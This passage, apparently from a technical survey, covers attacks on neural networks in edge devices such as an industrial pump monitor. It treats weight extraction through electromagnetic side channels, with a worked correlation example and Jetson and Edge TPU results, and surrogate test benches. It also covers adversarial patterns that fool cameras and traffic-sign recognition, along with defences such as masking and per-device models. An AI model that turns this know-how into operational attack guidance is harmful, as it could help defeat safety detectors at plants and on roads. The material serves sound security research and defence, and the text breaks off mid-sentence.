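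The wires between chips can also expose the weights. In the Hermes attack, researchers reconstructed a whole neural network, including its weights, from unencrypted traffic they recorded between a processor and its accelerator. Encrypting stored files does not prevent this if the processor decrypts the weights before sending them.

Running the model inside a TEE hides it from the device's other software, including the operating system. Edge TEEs usually have little memory, however, so many designs protect only some of the model's layers. DarkneTZ, for example, places selected layers in the TEE of an Arm processor. An attacker who controls the operating system can still read the layers outside the TEE.

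The exposed layers can help the attacker work out the hidden ones. Many companies build a private model by retraining a public one, so an attacker who identifies the public model already knows much of what the TEE should hide. The paper that introduced TEESlice demonstrated this weakness and proposed separating the public and private parts before training, so that the TEE protects everything secret.

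A TEE can also pass heavy calculations to a faster, unprotected accelerator. Slalom does this and checks the results, but it sends the accelerator readable weights. ShadowNet disguises the weights before sending them. Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's published results, but they had to divide each model, transform its weights and write separate programs for the protected and unprotected sides. They could not test it on the models they had collected from apps. The pump monitor's network may be small enough to fit entirely inside a TEE, which would avoid dividing it.

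Even a model that fits entirely inside a TEE can leak. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes how decision trees were stolen from TEEs on Intel and AMD processors. A decision tree is a model that classifies an input through a series of simple tests. The attacker controlled the software around the TEE and used side channels to learn about the calculation inside it. Two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, misused a processor's power-management controls to cause errors inside TEEs made by Arm and Intel. Oesch and colleagues therefore ask manufacturers to state which physical attacks they have tested a TEE against.

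### How emissions reveal a weight

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, because switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes energy. An attacker who measures either one can recover the model's weights one at a time, by guessing each weight's value and checking the guess against the measurements.

The attacker runs the model on known inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and measures the emission $m_k$ for each. For a guessed weight $w$, they calculate the number the chip would produce and predict its leakage $h_k(w)$. One simple prediction is the count of ones when that number is written in binary. The attacker then calculates the correlation between predictions and measurements,

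$$r(w)=\frac{\sum_k \big(h_k(w)-\bar h(w)\big)\big(m_k-\bar m\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \big(h_k(w)-\bar h(w)\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \big(m_k-\bar m\big)^2}},$$

where a bar marks an average over all inputs. The guess with the highest correlation is the best estimate of the weight.

Suppose the attacker knows that a weight is 3, 5 or 7, and that the chip multiplies it by each input. With a weight of 5 and an input of 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the predicted leakage is 4. The table compares the predictions with four invented measurements.

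| Input | Measured emission | Prediction if weight is 3 | Prediction if weight is 5 | Prediction if weight is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 4.8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | **−0.13** | **0.97** | **0.88** |

The best guess is 5, but 7 is a close second, and four measurements are too few to tell them apart reliably. Real measurements contain far more noise because other parts of the chip are working at the same time, so attackers may need millions of measurements.

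A neuron combines many weights, but the chip adds up their contributions in steps. In the simplest case, the running total after step $j$ is

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j.$$

If the attacker knows $s_{j-1}$, the only unknown in the next total is $w_j$. Recovering nine 8-bit weights one at a time takes at most $9 \times 256 = 2{,}304$ guesses, while guessing all nine together would take up to $256^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. However, a mistake in one weight also makes the later totals wrong.

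### Weights from Nvidia Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025) applied this method to two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers with graphics processors for robots, cameras and other edge devices. Earlier attacks had extracted weights from simpler chips, but not from graphics processors, where many calculations run at once and obscure each other's emissions.

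The attacker needs physical possession of the board and must remove its heat sink to place an electromagnetic probe. They must also know the network's architecture and have an identical board, on which they run networks with known weights to learn when each weight leaks. The researchers recorded the emissions with a laboratory oscilloscope and used a graphics card to speed up the calculations. They targeted a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network.

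| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Control over inputs | Inputs known to the attacker | Inputs chosen by the attacker, where needed to simplify the search |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align measurements | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
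| Calculation time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The whole network has millions of parameters. Recovering a million of them at six minutes each would take more than 11 years, although the attacker could divide the work among many computers. Deeper layers on the Orin Nano are also harder to copy, because the chip adds four products in one step. The attacker must either guess four 8-bit weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations, or find inputs that set three of the products to zero. Horvath and colleagues concluded that copying the full network was beyond their resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

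They reported the weakness to Nvidia, which acknowledged it and advised users to prevent physical access. This may help a plant protect its own boards, but an attacker can still buy a product that contains the same model.

The experiment on the Jetson Nano used random weights, and a trained network may be harder to copy. Qaiss and colleagues tested this with simulated, noise-free measurements. They needed 5,000 measurements to build a copy as accurate as the original for an 8-layer network, and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, which they counted as 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. In the same kind of simulation, fewer than ten measurements were enough to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. With realistic noise, recovering even a network's first layer took more than ten million measurements.

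They give two reasons for the difficulty. First, a network discards detail as it works towards an answer, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less between inputs, which makes the guesses harder to tell apart. Second, rounding makes different weights look the same. In 16-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so two guesses whose products differ by 0.001 often produce the same running total.

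An attacker who wants to deceive a model doesn't need its exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues point out that an approximate copy can serve as a surrogate for designing deceptive inputs, and they found that making one took orders of magnitude fewer measurements than making an exact copy. Their results with realistic noise suggest that even approximate copying remains impractical for large networks.

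Attack methods are improving. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights from a Jetson Orin Nano's specialised matrix-calculation units, which *BarraCUDA* had not attacked. It needed fewer measurements because it combined several calculations that used the same weight. In an exploratory test on a desktop graphics card running a language model, it also detected leakage from a metre away, through glass.

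Extraction could be easier on the pump monitor because its network has only about 80,000 weights and a microcontroller, the kind of simple processor common in sensors, performs fewer calculations at once than a graphics processor. Batina and colleagues recovered weights from a small microcontroller in 2019, although *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the extraction did not succeed on a 32-bit one. The published methods would also need changes to work on the monitor, because it processes pulses instead of ordinary numbers.

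### Layer settings and inputs from Google's Edge TPU

*TPUXtract* shows how an attacker could obtain the architecture that *BarraCUDA* assumes they already know. Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks on small devices. They used the chip's emissions to recover each layer's type and settings, such as the number and size of its filters, but not its weights.

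The researchers identified the network one layer at a time. They considered about 5,500 possible configurations for each layer, which gives about 30 million combinations for two layers, so testing whole networks would quickly become impossible. They ran every possible first layer on the chip, compared its emissions with the target's, and kept the best match. They then placed each possible second layer behind it and repeated the comparison. This took about three hours per layer, so the smallest network they tested, with 28 layers, took three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, took a month.

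Across 18 networks for tasks such as image classification and object detection, the attack identified 99.91 percent of the settings correctly. The errors were small. In one network, the attack found 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

The attacker must be able to run their own networks on the device, send inputs to the target network and measure emissions close to the chip. Kurian and colleagues also configured the board to signal when each run began, which a commercial product might not do. For networks with branches, they assumed the attacker would correctly guess which layers fed into which. They reported the weakness to Google and proposed adding dummy operations or changing the order of the layers from run to run. Both would make the emissions harder to match with a known layer, but dummy operations would use extra time and energy.

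The same chip also leaks the data it processes. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) used a generative neural network to reconstruct input images from the Edge TPU's emissions. The attack worked on several network architectures. On a factory's inspection camera, a similar attack could reveal images of the products even if the camera never sent them over a network.

Emissions can also reveal a model's answers. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, recovered the classes of inputs and outputs from an FPGA and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Their method didn't need detailed knowledge of the hardware or software. In principle, it could give an attacker tapping a sensor line the labels they lack, but the attacker would first have to train the method and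 then place a probe near the working device.

### Hiding weights from measurements

Shielding a chip reduces its emissions, and added noise makes them harder to interpret. The emissions still depend on the weights, so an attacker may overcome these defenses by taking more measurements or removing the shield.

Masking attacks the problem more directly by splitting each sensitive value into random parts. A chip could store a weight of 5 as 9 and −4 in one run, then as 2 and 3 in the next. It multiplies the input by each part separately, and the results still add up to the right answer:

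$$w x = r x + (w-r)x,$$

where the chip chooses a new random number $r$ each time. A measurement of either part alone reveals nothing about the weight if the chip draws $r$ properly. Practical designs use arithmetic with a fixed range of numbers to make this possible.

Masking must cover the whole calculation, including memory transfers and activation functions, which are harder to split than multiplication. Oesch and colleagues cite designs by Dubey and colleagues in which masking increased the product of chip area and calculation time by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise a survey that found masking too demanding for models on microcontrollers, but secure boot and protection against memory reading practical.

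Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs its multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight caused the leakage at a given moment. If nine weights are shuffled, only one in nine measurements of that moment would involve the weight the attacker wants. But researchers have recovered the order of operations from side-channel measurements, which lets an attacker sort the measurements and continue as before. The random-number generator and the scheduler therefore need protection as well.

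Another way to change what an attacker measures is to change the weights themselves while keeping the model's behaviour the same, by rescaling and reordering the neurons of a ReLU network. Oesch and colleagues describe this for a hidden layer $h$ and the next layer's output $z$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad z = Vh+c.$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ hold the weights, and $b$ and $c$ are the biases. The device chooses a permutation matrix $P$, which puts the neurons in a new order, and a diagonal matrix $D$, which multiplies each neuron by a positive number. It replaces the stored parameters with

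$$W' = DPW, \qquad b' = DPb, \qquad V' = VP^{\mathsf T}D^{-1}.$$

Because ReLU only turns negative numbers into zero, reordering neurons or scaling them by positive factors before the ReLU has the same effect as doing it afterwards. The new hidden layer is therefore $h' = DPh$, and the next layer reverses the change:

$$V'h' + c = VP^{\mathsf T}D^{-1}DPh + c = Vh+c.$$

If the device randomly rescales its weights and reorders its neurons each time it starts, a weight of 0.4 might become 0.8 in a different neuron. Measurements taken before and after a restart are then of different values, so averaging them no longer removes the noise from a single weight. A 2024 NXP patent application describes the technique, including a version that changes the weights for every input.

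Changing the weights only at startup gives limited protection against an attacker who holds the device, because they can leave it running while they collect measurements. Changing the weights for every input prevents this but takes more computation and storage. The technique can reorder the signs of the weights but doesn't otherwise change them. A fully extracted model also still works, because every version computes the same function.

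The identity is exact only without rounding, so scaling can change the output of a model with low-precision weights. The identity also fails for ReLU6, a variant of ReLU that limits each neuron's output to 6. MobileNet V1, one of the networks in the *TPUXtract* experiments, uses ReLU6. A device could still reorder such a network's neurons, but Oesch and colleagues leave open whether these transformations would add much to masking and shuffling.

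### Limiting what a stolen copy is worth

Hardware binding makes a model depend on a secret in the original device, so a copied file does not work elsewhere. One scheme, HPNN, trains a network to give correct answers only when the hardware holds a secret key. Researchers later recovered information about the key without reading it from the device. They analysed the locked network's architecture and weights and queried a working copy for output scores.

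Watermarking can help an owner prove that a model was stolen. The owner can embed a pattern in the weights or train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. If every device contains a different mark, the owner may also be able to trace which one leaked. The mark has to survive retraining, pruning and attempts to find it by comparing several copies. Even a durable mark cannot stop an attacker from using the model in private to practise deceiving it.

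The manufacturer can refuse to send a stolen device new keys and updates, but it cannot take back weights the attacker already has. Hardware binding also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps the device from testing inputs on the model, because the genuine hardware still runs it.

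## What does rebuilding the device give an attacker?

An attacker who rebuilds the device can try to deceive the model thousands of times in private, see how close each attempt came, and use only the successful inputs at the plant. If they instead made 100 attempts at the plant, each with a 5 percent chance of alerting someone, they would have only a 0.6 percent chance of going unnoticed.

The results carry over only if the bench makes the same decisions as the deployed device. A copied model on its own may not.

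### What the model file leaves out

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, writes the output of a deployed network as $r(x;\theta,\mathcal{E})$. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{E}$ for the environment, which includes the hardware, the number format and the order of the calculations. An industrial monitor also has preprocessing $P$ before the network and a threshold $\tau$ after it. For one window of data $x$, it detects a fault when

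$$r\big(P(x);\theta,\mathcal{E}\big) \ge \tau.$$

An attacker who has copied only $\theta$ lacks $P$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $\tau$. Oesch and colleagues recommend that operators keep an approved list of each device's model, preprocessing, software and accelerator settings. An attacker needs much the same information to build a faithful test bench.

The alarm logic comes after all of this and can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the pump monitor sounds an alarm after detecting a fault in three windows in a row, and an attacker can hide the fault in 60 percent of windows. If the model detects the fault in a share $q$ of windows, independently each time, the average number of windows before the alarm sounds is

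$$\frac{1-q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3}.$$

With $q = 0.4$, this is about 24 windows, or one minute. To hide the fault for an average of a month, the attacker would have to succeed in about 99 percent of windows. Real windows are not independent, since a disturbance that works once may keep working. But a test on single windows would miss the problem.

The network may also change when it is prepared for the device. Manufacturers often convert a trained model to 8-bit numbers. To measure how conversion affects individual decisions, Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with the documented settings of four common tools. The 34 strict full-precision conversions gave the same answer as the original on every test input. Some 8-bit conversions of the image classifiers ruined their accuracy, and those that preserved it still changed 2.4 to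 4.1 percent of decisions. In one case the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

The 8-bit version also depends on a sample of calibration data, which the tool uses to choose the range of numbers for each layer. Two versions of one classifier, made with the same tool but different calibration samples, disagreed on 3.4 percent of images. An attacker who steals the full-precision original from the manufacturer may therefore be unable to reproduce the version on the device. Copying the 8-bit file from the device avoids this problem.

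Where accuracy held up, most of the decisions that changed had been close ones for the original model. An input altered just enough to change the answer also produces a close decision, so it may work on the bench and fail on the target. Close decisions can also help show whether a bench is faithful. Rane selected the 200 inputs with the closest decisions from a separate set, and they exposed every conversion that changed at least 0.5 percent of decisions in the main test. An attacker who could get the target's answers to such inputs could run the same kind of check.

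### Does the bench need the same chip?

An attacker may need only a similar board to reproduce the outputs of an 8-bit model running on an ordinary Arm processor. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards spanning three processor generations. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs on all four. Two larger 8-bit networks also gave identical outputs on the two boards that could run them.

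The full-precision version was less consistent. When the researchers switched to a different set of calculation routines on the same board, its scores changed slightly for all 1,000 test images, but no labels changed. Unlike whole-number sums, full-precision sums depend on the order in which the processor adds and rounds the numbers. A slight change in score could still change an anomaly detector's result if its reading is close to the threshold.

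The same match may not hold on a laptop. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra traced one cause to an instruction that caps intermediate sums on some x86 processors, the type in most PCs. Specialised accelerators vary too. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, reports that no two graphics processors or neural accelerators gave identical outputs when running the same quantised model on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm hardware. If the target uses an accelerator, an attacker who needs an exact match would be safest using the same one.

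### Surrogate, emulator or second unit

The easiest test bench to run is a surrogate model on the attacker's own computer. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) built surrogates of two image models running on microcontroller boards. They assumed an attacker with temporary access who could replace the camera's signal with chosen images and see only the resulting label. The attack used 50,000 images, which would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board and model. The surrogates agreed with the 8-bit target models on 79 to 84 percent of test images.

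Feeding the pump monitor 50,000 windows in real time would take about 35 hours. An attacker who could inject recorded vibration digitally might finish sooner, but would also need suitable recordings, including some of faults. Huckelberry and colleagues had an easier task because they used images from the models' original training sets.

An emulator is a program that imitates the device's hardware so that its original software can run on another computer. It lets the attacker pause, inspect and repeat every step, but fails if it cannot imitate a component the model needs. An attacker who buys a second unit avoids this problem because it has the real components.

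| Test bench | Main cost | Faithfulness | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software surrogate | Input-output pairs or a copied model, and training time | Approximate; 79 to 84 percent agreement in the experiments by Huckelberry and colleagues | Attacker must reproduce preprocessing, thresholds and alarm logic separately |
| Emulator | Extracting the software and imitating the hardware | Potentially high if the imitation is complete | May not support the accelerator |
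| Second unit | Buying the product and gaining enough access to test it | Highest if model, software version and settings match | Runs at the device's speed; lacks the plant's machine and mounting |

The second unit may differ from the target if the operator has changed the target's threshold or the manufacturer has updated the product. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) notes that embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years, so a new unit may not contain the same parts as an installed one. The paper also cites research in which differences in low-level processing, including how a camera processes images, changed a model's predictions from one device to another.

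An attacker can design deceptive inputs on a surrogate model, then test them on a second unit to see which ones deceive the real product.

### HiddenLayer's Wyze camera bench

The security company HiddenLayer built such a bench from Wyze home security cameras that detect people with a model on the device (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024, *AI'll Be Watching You*). The study followed an attack on a commercial device from its software to a deceptive picture, though these are consumer products and Wyze may have changed them since.

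The researchers bought cameras, used software flaws to gain control of them, and examined their files. Wyze later patched the flaw they used on the newest camera. The researchers found the person-detection model inside a software library, with its labels and confidence thresholds in separate configuration files. They also found six other model files in one camera's memory, but the camera worked normally after they deleted those files. An attacker who copied one of them could have spent weeks working out how to deceive a model the camera didn't use.

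The researchers could not run the detector in an emulator because the detector depended on a neural accelerator that the emulator could not imitate. They then wrote their own program to run it on the camera, which had the real accelerator, but the program drew boxes in the wrong places because it lacked the right surrounding software. Finally, they passed test images to the camera's own detection program and read the confidence scores from its logs.

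Using the bench, the researchers found that a face alone did not trigger person detection and that the camera alerted its owner only when confidence exceeded 0.5. They could also edit the configuration files to suppress detections or label a person as a package. An attacker who could edit those files on the target camera would not need a deceptive picture. The bench is useful against other cameras, where the attacker can only change what is in front of the lens.

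The team searched digitally for pictures that lowered the confidence score, then printed a few and held them in front of a person. They then masked the pictures out of the resulting photos and ran the detector again to check that the pictures had lowered the score.

| Picture held in front of a person | Person confidence | Confidence for the pictured object | Person confidence after masking the picture |
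|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No detection | 0.87 (vehicle) | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | 0.81 |

The masked pictures still covered part of the person, so the obstruction alone doesn't explain the missed detections. The threshold also matters. In the dog result, the model still gave some confidence to a person being present, but not enough to send an alert.

The pictures worked inconsistently. Small changes in distance or angle could restore the detection, and Tracey and colleagues considered the pictures unsuitable for a realistic attack. They promised a second part on making digital attacks work in the physical world, but HiddenLayer appears not to have published it. Schulz discussed the camera research in HiddenLayer's podcast *hacking security camera ai*.

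### When a deceptive input transfers

An input designed on the rebuilt device is most likely to work against the original when the boundary between two answers is in nearly the same place in both models, or when the input is well past that boundary.

An early test on small boards covered the easiest case, where the model stays the same and only the hardware changes. In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) designed deceptive inputs on a powerful computer and tried them on a Raspberry Pi and an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller. One model recognised handwritten digits and the other recognised gestures from time-series data, which are closer to the pump's vibration readings. The strongest attacks caused errors on 67.9 percent of digits and 95.8 percent of gestures, the same rates as on the original computer. With a much weaker disturbance, the rates on the boards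 were 2.5 and 12.2 percent.

Shah and colleagues also trained surrogate models, but they designed these inputs using the target model itself. Their results suggest that running a model on a small board does not protect it, but they do not show how useful an imperfect copy would be to an attacker.

Quantisation can weaken transfer by changing how the model responds to small disturbances. It replaces a value $v$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

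$$Q(v) = s \cdot \text{round}(v/s).$$

With a rounding step of 0.1, raising a value from 1.02 to 1.04 has no effect, because both round to 1.0. Raising it from 1.04 to 1.06 changes the rounded value from 1.0 to 1.1, which makes the 0.02 disturbance five times larger. A disturbance of the same size can therefore disappear in one part of a network and grow in another.

*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested this by designing deceptive images on full-precision models and presenting them to 8-bit versions. The next table compares some of its results with newer ones from Huckelberry and colleagues. All the results are for small classifiers that labeled CIFAR-10 photographs with 85 to 88 percent accuracy before the attack.

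| Attack method | Model used to design the images | Accuracy left, full-precision target | Accuracy left, 8-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool: smallest change that crosses the border | Full-precision original | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| Square: random square patches | Full-precision original | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| JSMA: large changes to the most influential pixels | Full-precision original | 0.0% | 34.0% |
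| PGD: repeated small steps, up to a fixed limit | Surrogate trained on the target's labels | 40.2% | 38.0% |

DeepFool images transferred worst, probably because they stop just past the model's decision boundary. The other two attacks from 2024 lost some of their effect but still caused most images to be misclassified. An attacker with a test bench can make an input more likely to transfer by pushing it further past the boundary, but this requires a larger disturbance.

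Quantisation also makes it harder to design attacks directly on an 8-bit model, because many small changes to the input leave its output unchanged. When Costa and Pinto ran the Square attack directly on the 8-bit classifier, it classified 82.3 percent of images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 29.9 percent when they designed the images on the full-precision version. A model that seems robust under direct attack may therefore be much weaker against an attacker who has a full-precision copy.

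Huckelberry and colleagues applied this idea without access to the original. Their full-precision surrogate matched only about five in six of the target's answers, yet images designed on it cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 percent. The attack was about as effective on full-precision models, so the surrogate seems to have avoided the difficulty that quantisation causes other attacks, rather than exploited a weakness in quantisation. The researchers still describe the attack as specific to quantised hardware, because other attacks do better on full-precision models.

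The attack did much less damage to a model that decided whether an image contained a person, lowering its accuracy from 86.1 percent to between 73.4 and 75.7 percent. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-answer model is harder to deceive because it has only one boundary between answers. Many industrial fault detectors also have just two answers, so the larger drop on ten-category photographs may exaggerate the risk to them. The researchers fed every image in digitally, and printed versions would face the same problems of distance and angle as HiddenLayer's pictures.

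### One captured device and the rest of the fleet

Manufacturers usually install the same model on every unit of a product, so an input that deceives one captured unit is likely to deceive the others. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that common defences fail in this situation. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deceptive inputs by including them in its training data, gave some protection when the attacker lacked the trained model but stopped none of the attacks when the attacker had an identical copy.

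The proposed remedy, VeilNN, gives each device a different version of the model. It adds, splits and merges layers and slightly changes the weights, while trying to preserve the model's normal answers. With moderate changes, 49 percent of attacks designed on one version failed on another. The changes reduced performance on the original task by an average of 3.3 percent.

An overlapping team proposed a simpler method called BMO. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, treat each row of weights $w$ as an arrow with length $m$ and direction $d$. BMO adds random noise $\Delta$ to the largest elements of the direction but keeps the length:

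$$w' = m\,\frac{d+\Delta}{\lVert d+\Delta\rVert}.$$

The idea is that the length mainly determines the answers to ordinary inputs, while the direction shapes the border that an attacker exploits. On average, 68.7 percent of attacks failed, versus 22.3 percent with the best existing defence in the comparison. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by about one percentage point, to 97.5 percent. The method still worked after conversion to 16-bit numbers, with slightly less protection at moderate noise levels. The researchers did not report results for 8-bit models.

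The two experiments counted success differently, so BMO's much better score is not directly comparable with VeilNN's. In the BMO test, an attack succeeded only if it produced the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted, while in the VeilNN test any wrong answer counted. A fault detector with two possible answers can give only one wrong answer, so the two measures are the same there, and BMO might do worse than its average suggests. Both teams used standard image datasets and described no tests on physical devices.

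Both defences depend heavily on keeping the manufacturer's original model secret. Against VeilNN, attacks designed on the original succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those designed on another device's version. Against BMO at its strongest setting, the success rates were 54 percent and 11 percent. An attacker who stole the original from the manufacturer's servers could therefore undo much of the benefit of giving each device its own model.

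Capturing several devices may have a similar effect. In the simplest case, device $i$ holds the weights $w_i = w + n_i$, where $w$ is the original and $n_i$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging the weights from $k$ devices leaves noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Averaging across nine devices would cut the typical size of the noise to a third. BMO's rescaling makes the average less exact, and VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to stop attackers from matching weights across devices. Both papers acknowledge that an attacker could pool captured models, but neither measured how protection falls as the number of devices grows.

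Oesch and colleagues also object that models with different weights may still share weaknesses, since deceptive inputs often transfer even between models trained independently. They expect the benefit of diversity to shrink as an attacker captures more devices. To test this, they propose designing attacks on one or several captured models, trying them on devices the attacker has not seen, and reporting success for each number of models captured. Until someone runs that test, a manufacturer cannot know whether VeilNN or BMO would protect a fleet against an attacker who can buy ten units.

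Diversity also means the manufacturer must validate and update many models instead of one. Monitors on two identical pumps might give different warnings under the same conditions, and maintenance staff would have to work out whether the cause was the pump or its monitor's version of the model. Even if the models differ, an attacker may be able to take control of all the monitors without deceiving any model if they share a password or a firmware flaw.

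## Do deceptive inputs survive the physical world?

Some deceptive inputs work outside the laboratory, but success on a computer doesn't reliably predict which ones will. In one set of road tests, false traffic signs deceived two commercial cars in 97 percent of runs. In another, researchers tried to hide real signs using 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and 28 never worked.

An attacker can physically manipulate a model's input in two ways. They can change the scene the sensor observes, for example by sticking a printed pattern on a part, so that the sensor correctly records something misleading. Or they can use out-of-band injection, in which an outside signal interferes with the sensor's electronics and produces a false reading.

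### Designing a pattern for many conditions

A pattern that deceives a model in one photograph may fail when the camera moves, as HiddenLayer's printed pictures did. Attackers therefore look for a pattern $\delta$ that works well on average over many conditions:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(s(t(x,\delta))),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $x$ is the original scene, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of changes the attacker can produce, such as colours a printer can print.
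- $t$ is one combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting, drawn from the range $T$ that the attacker expects.
- $s$ is the sensor's response, which turns the light that arrives into numbers.
- $f$ is the model, or a surrogate for it, and $y^*$ is the answer the attacker wants.
- $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from $y^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the conditions.

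A computer can't try every condition, so it draws a random batch of them, calculates the average loss, adjusts the pattern and repeats. Suppose pattern A has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 0.9 from each side, while pattern B has a loss of 0.4 from all three angles. The averages are 0.63 and 0.4, so the method selects B, although A is better from straight ahead. If the attacker guesses the wrong range of conditions, even the pattern with the lowest average may fail at the plant.

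An attack can fail if it ignores the sensor's response $s$. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) attacked a traffic-sign classifier by putting a transparent display in front of its camera. Patterns calculated without accounting for the display and camera failed. Both devices altered the colours, the camera blurred the patterns because they were so close to the lens, and its exposure settings changed them again. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict how the camera would record a pattern, and included that network in the calculation. The resulting patterns were more robust to changing light than those from earlier physical attacks.

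The same formula applies to the pump monitor, where $x$ is the pump's own vibration, $\delta$ is the shaking the attacker adds, and $t$ includes the pump's speed and load. The response $s$ includes the mounting, the accelerometer's maximum reading and the sampling. An attacker with a second monitor on a bench can measure the accelerometer's part of $s$, but not how the plant's pump housing carries vibration to the sensor.

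### Tests on vehicles and traffic signs

Several recent experiments found that printed patterns remain effective outdoors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patches on or around cars, filmed from the air in sun and shade. On a side street, the patches on the cars cut the mean objectness score ratio, a measure of how strongly the detector still registered a vehicle, to between 0.20 and 0.34. *ARMOR* (2026) also reports that a physical patch was nearly as effective as its digital version, despite its lower resolution and the effect of surrounding light on its brightness.

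Patterns designed in a simulator can lose some of their effect on physical objects. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage designed in a driving simulator and applied to a 1:18 scale model. The camouflage succeeded in 66 to 73 percent of tests, depending on the type of detector. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

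An attack can also control what a machine does over time. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight and showed its camera a series of patterns on a phone screen. The steering followed the patterns, and the vehicle completed the attacker's whole sequence in every run in both test environments. While designing the patterns, the researchers had varied their brightness, contrast, size and blur.

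Two studies of traffic signs suggest that an attacker can often deceive a camera. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests in which two commercial cars were driven past altered signs, ten times per scenario. A false sign appeared on the car's display 97 percent of the time. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack using light that cameras detect but people don't see. The attack succeeded in 80 to 100 percent of outdoor tests, depending on the scenario, although bright surroundings can overpower the added light.

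Hiding a real sign from a commercial car is harder. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks and tried them on four recent car models. They designed the patterns on public surrogate models because they didn't have access to the cars' own recognition models. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 percent between models, but the rate on the cars was 6.7 percent. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, and the other 28 failed every time.

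One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, and those three cars still displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work for the whole approach, while a false sign needs to work only once.

Other parts of a system can also cancel out an attack on the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that made more than 70 percent of detections fail had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

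Published success rates may also overstate how well attacks work. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises studies of physical attacks for presenting isolated successes that hide an attack's limits. Its tests compare each pattern with a blank screen and with random noise, because any object that covers part of a target can make it harder to detect. *AdvScene* (2026) likewise finds that evaluation lags behind attack design.

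None of these tests took place in a factory. An attacker would have fewer conditions to plan for with a fixed inspection camera under constant lighting than with a moving car, but would still have to get the pattern onto the product, or into the camera's view, without anyone noticing.

### Deceiving one frame or ten

Suppose an inspection camera takes ten frames of each part, and a pattern on a defective part hides the defect in 60 percent of frames. If each frame is an independent chance, the probability that the defect escapes notice in all ten is

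$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6 percent. If the frames succeed or fail together, the probability is 60 percent. Both cases have the same success rate per frame, so that rate alone doesn't tell a plant how well its alarm will work.

Real frames usually fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all ten frames share the same result for a fraction $c$ of parts, and are independent for the rest:

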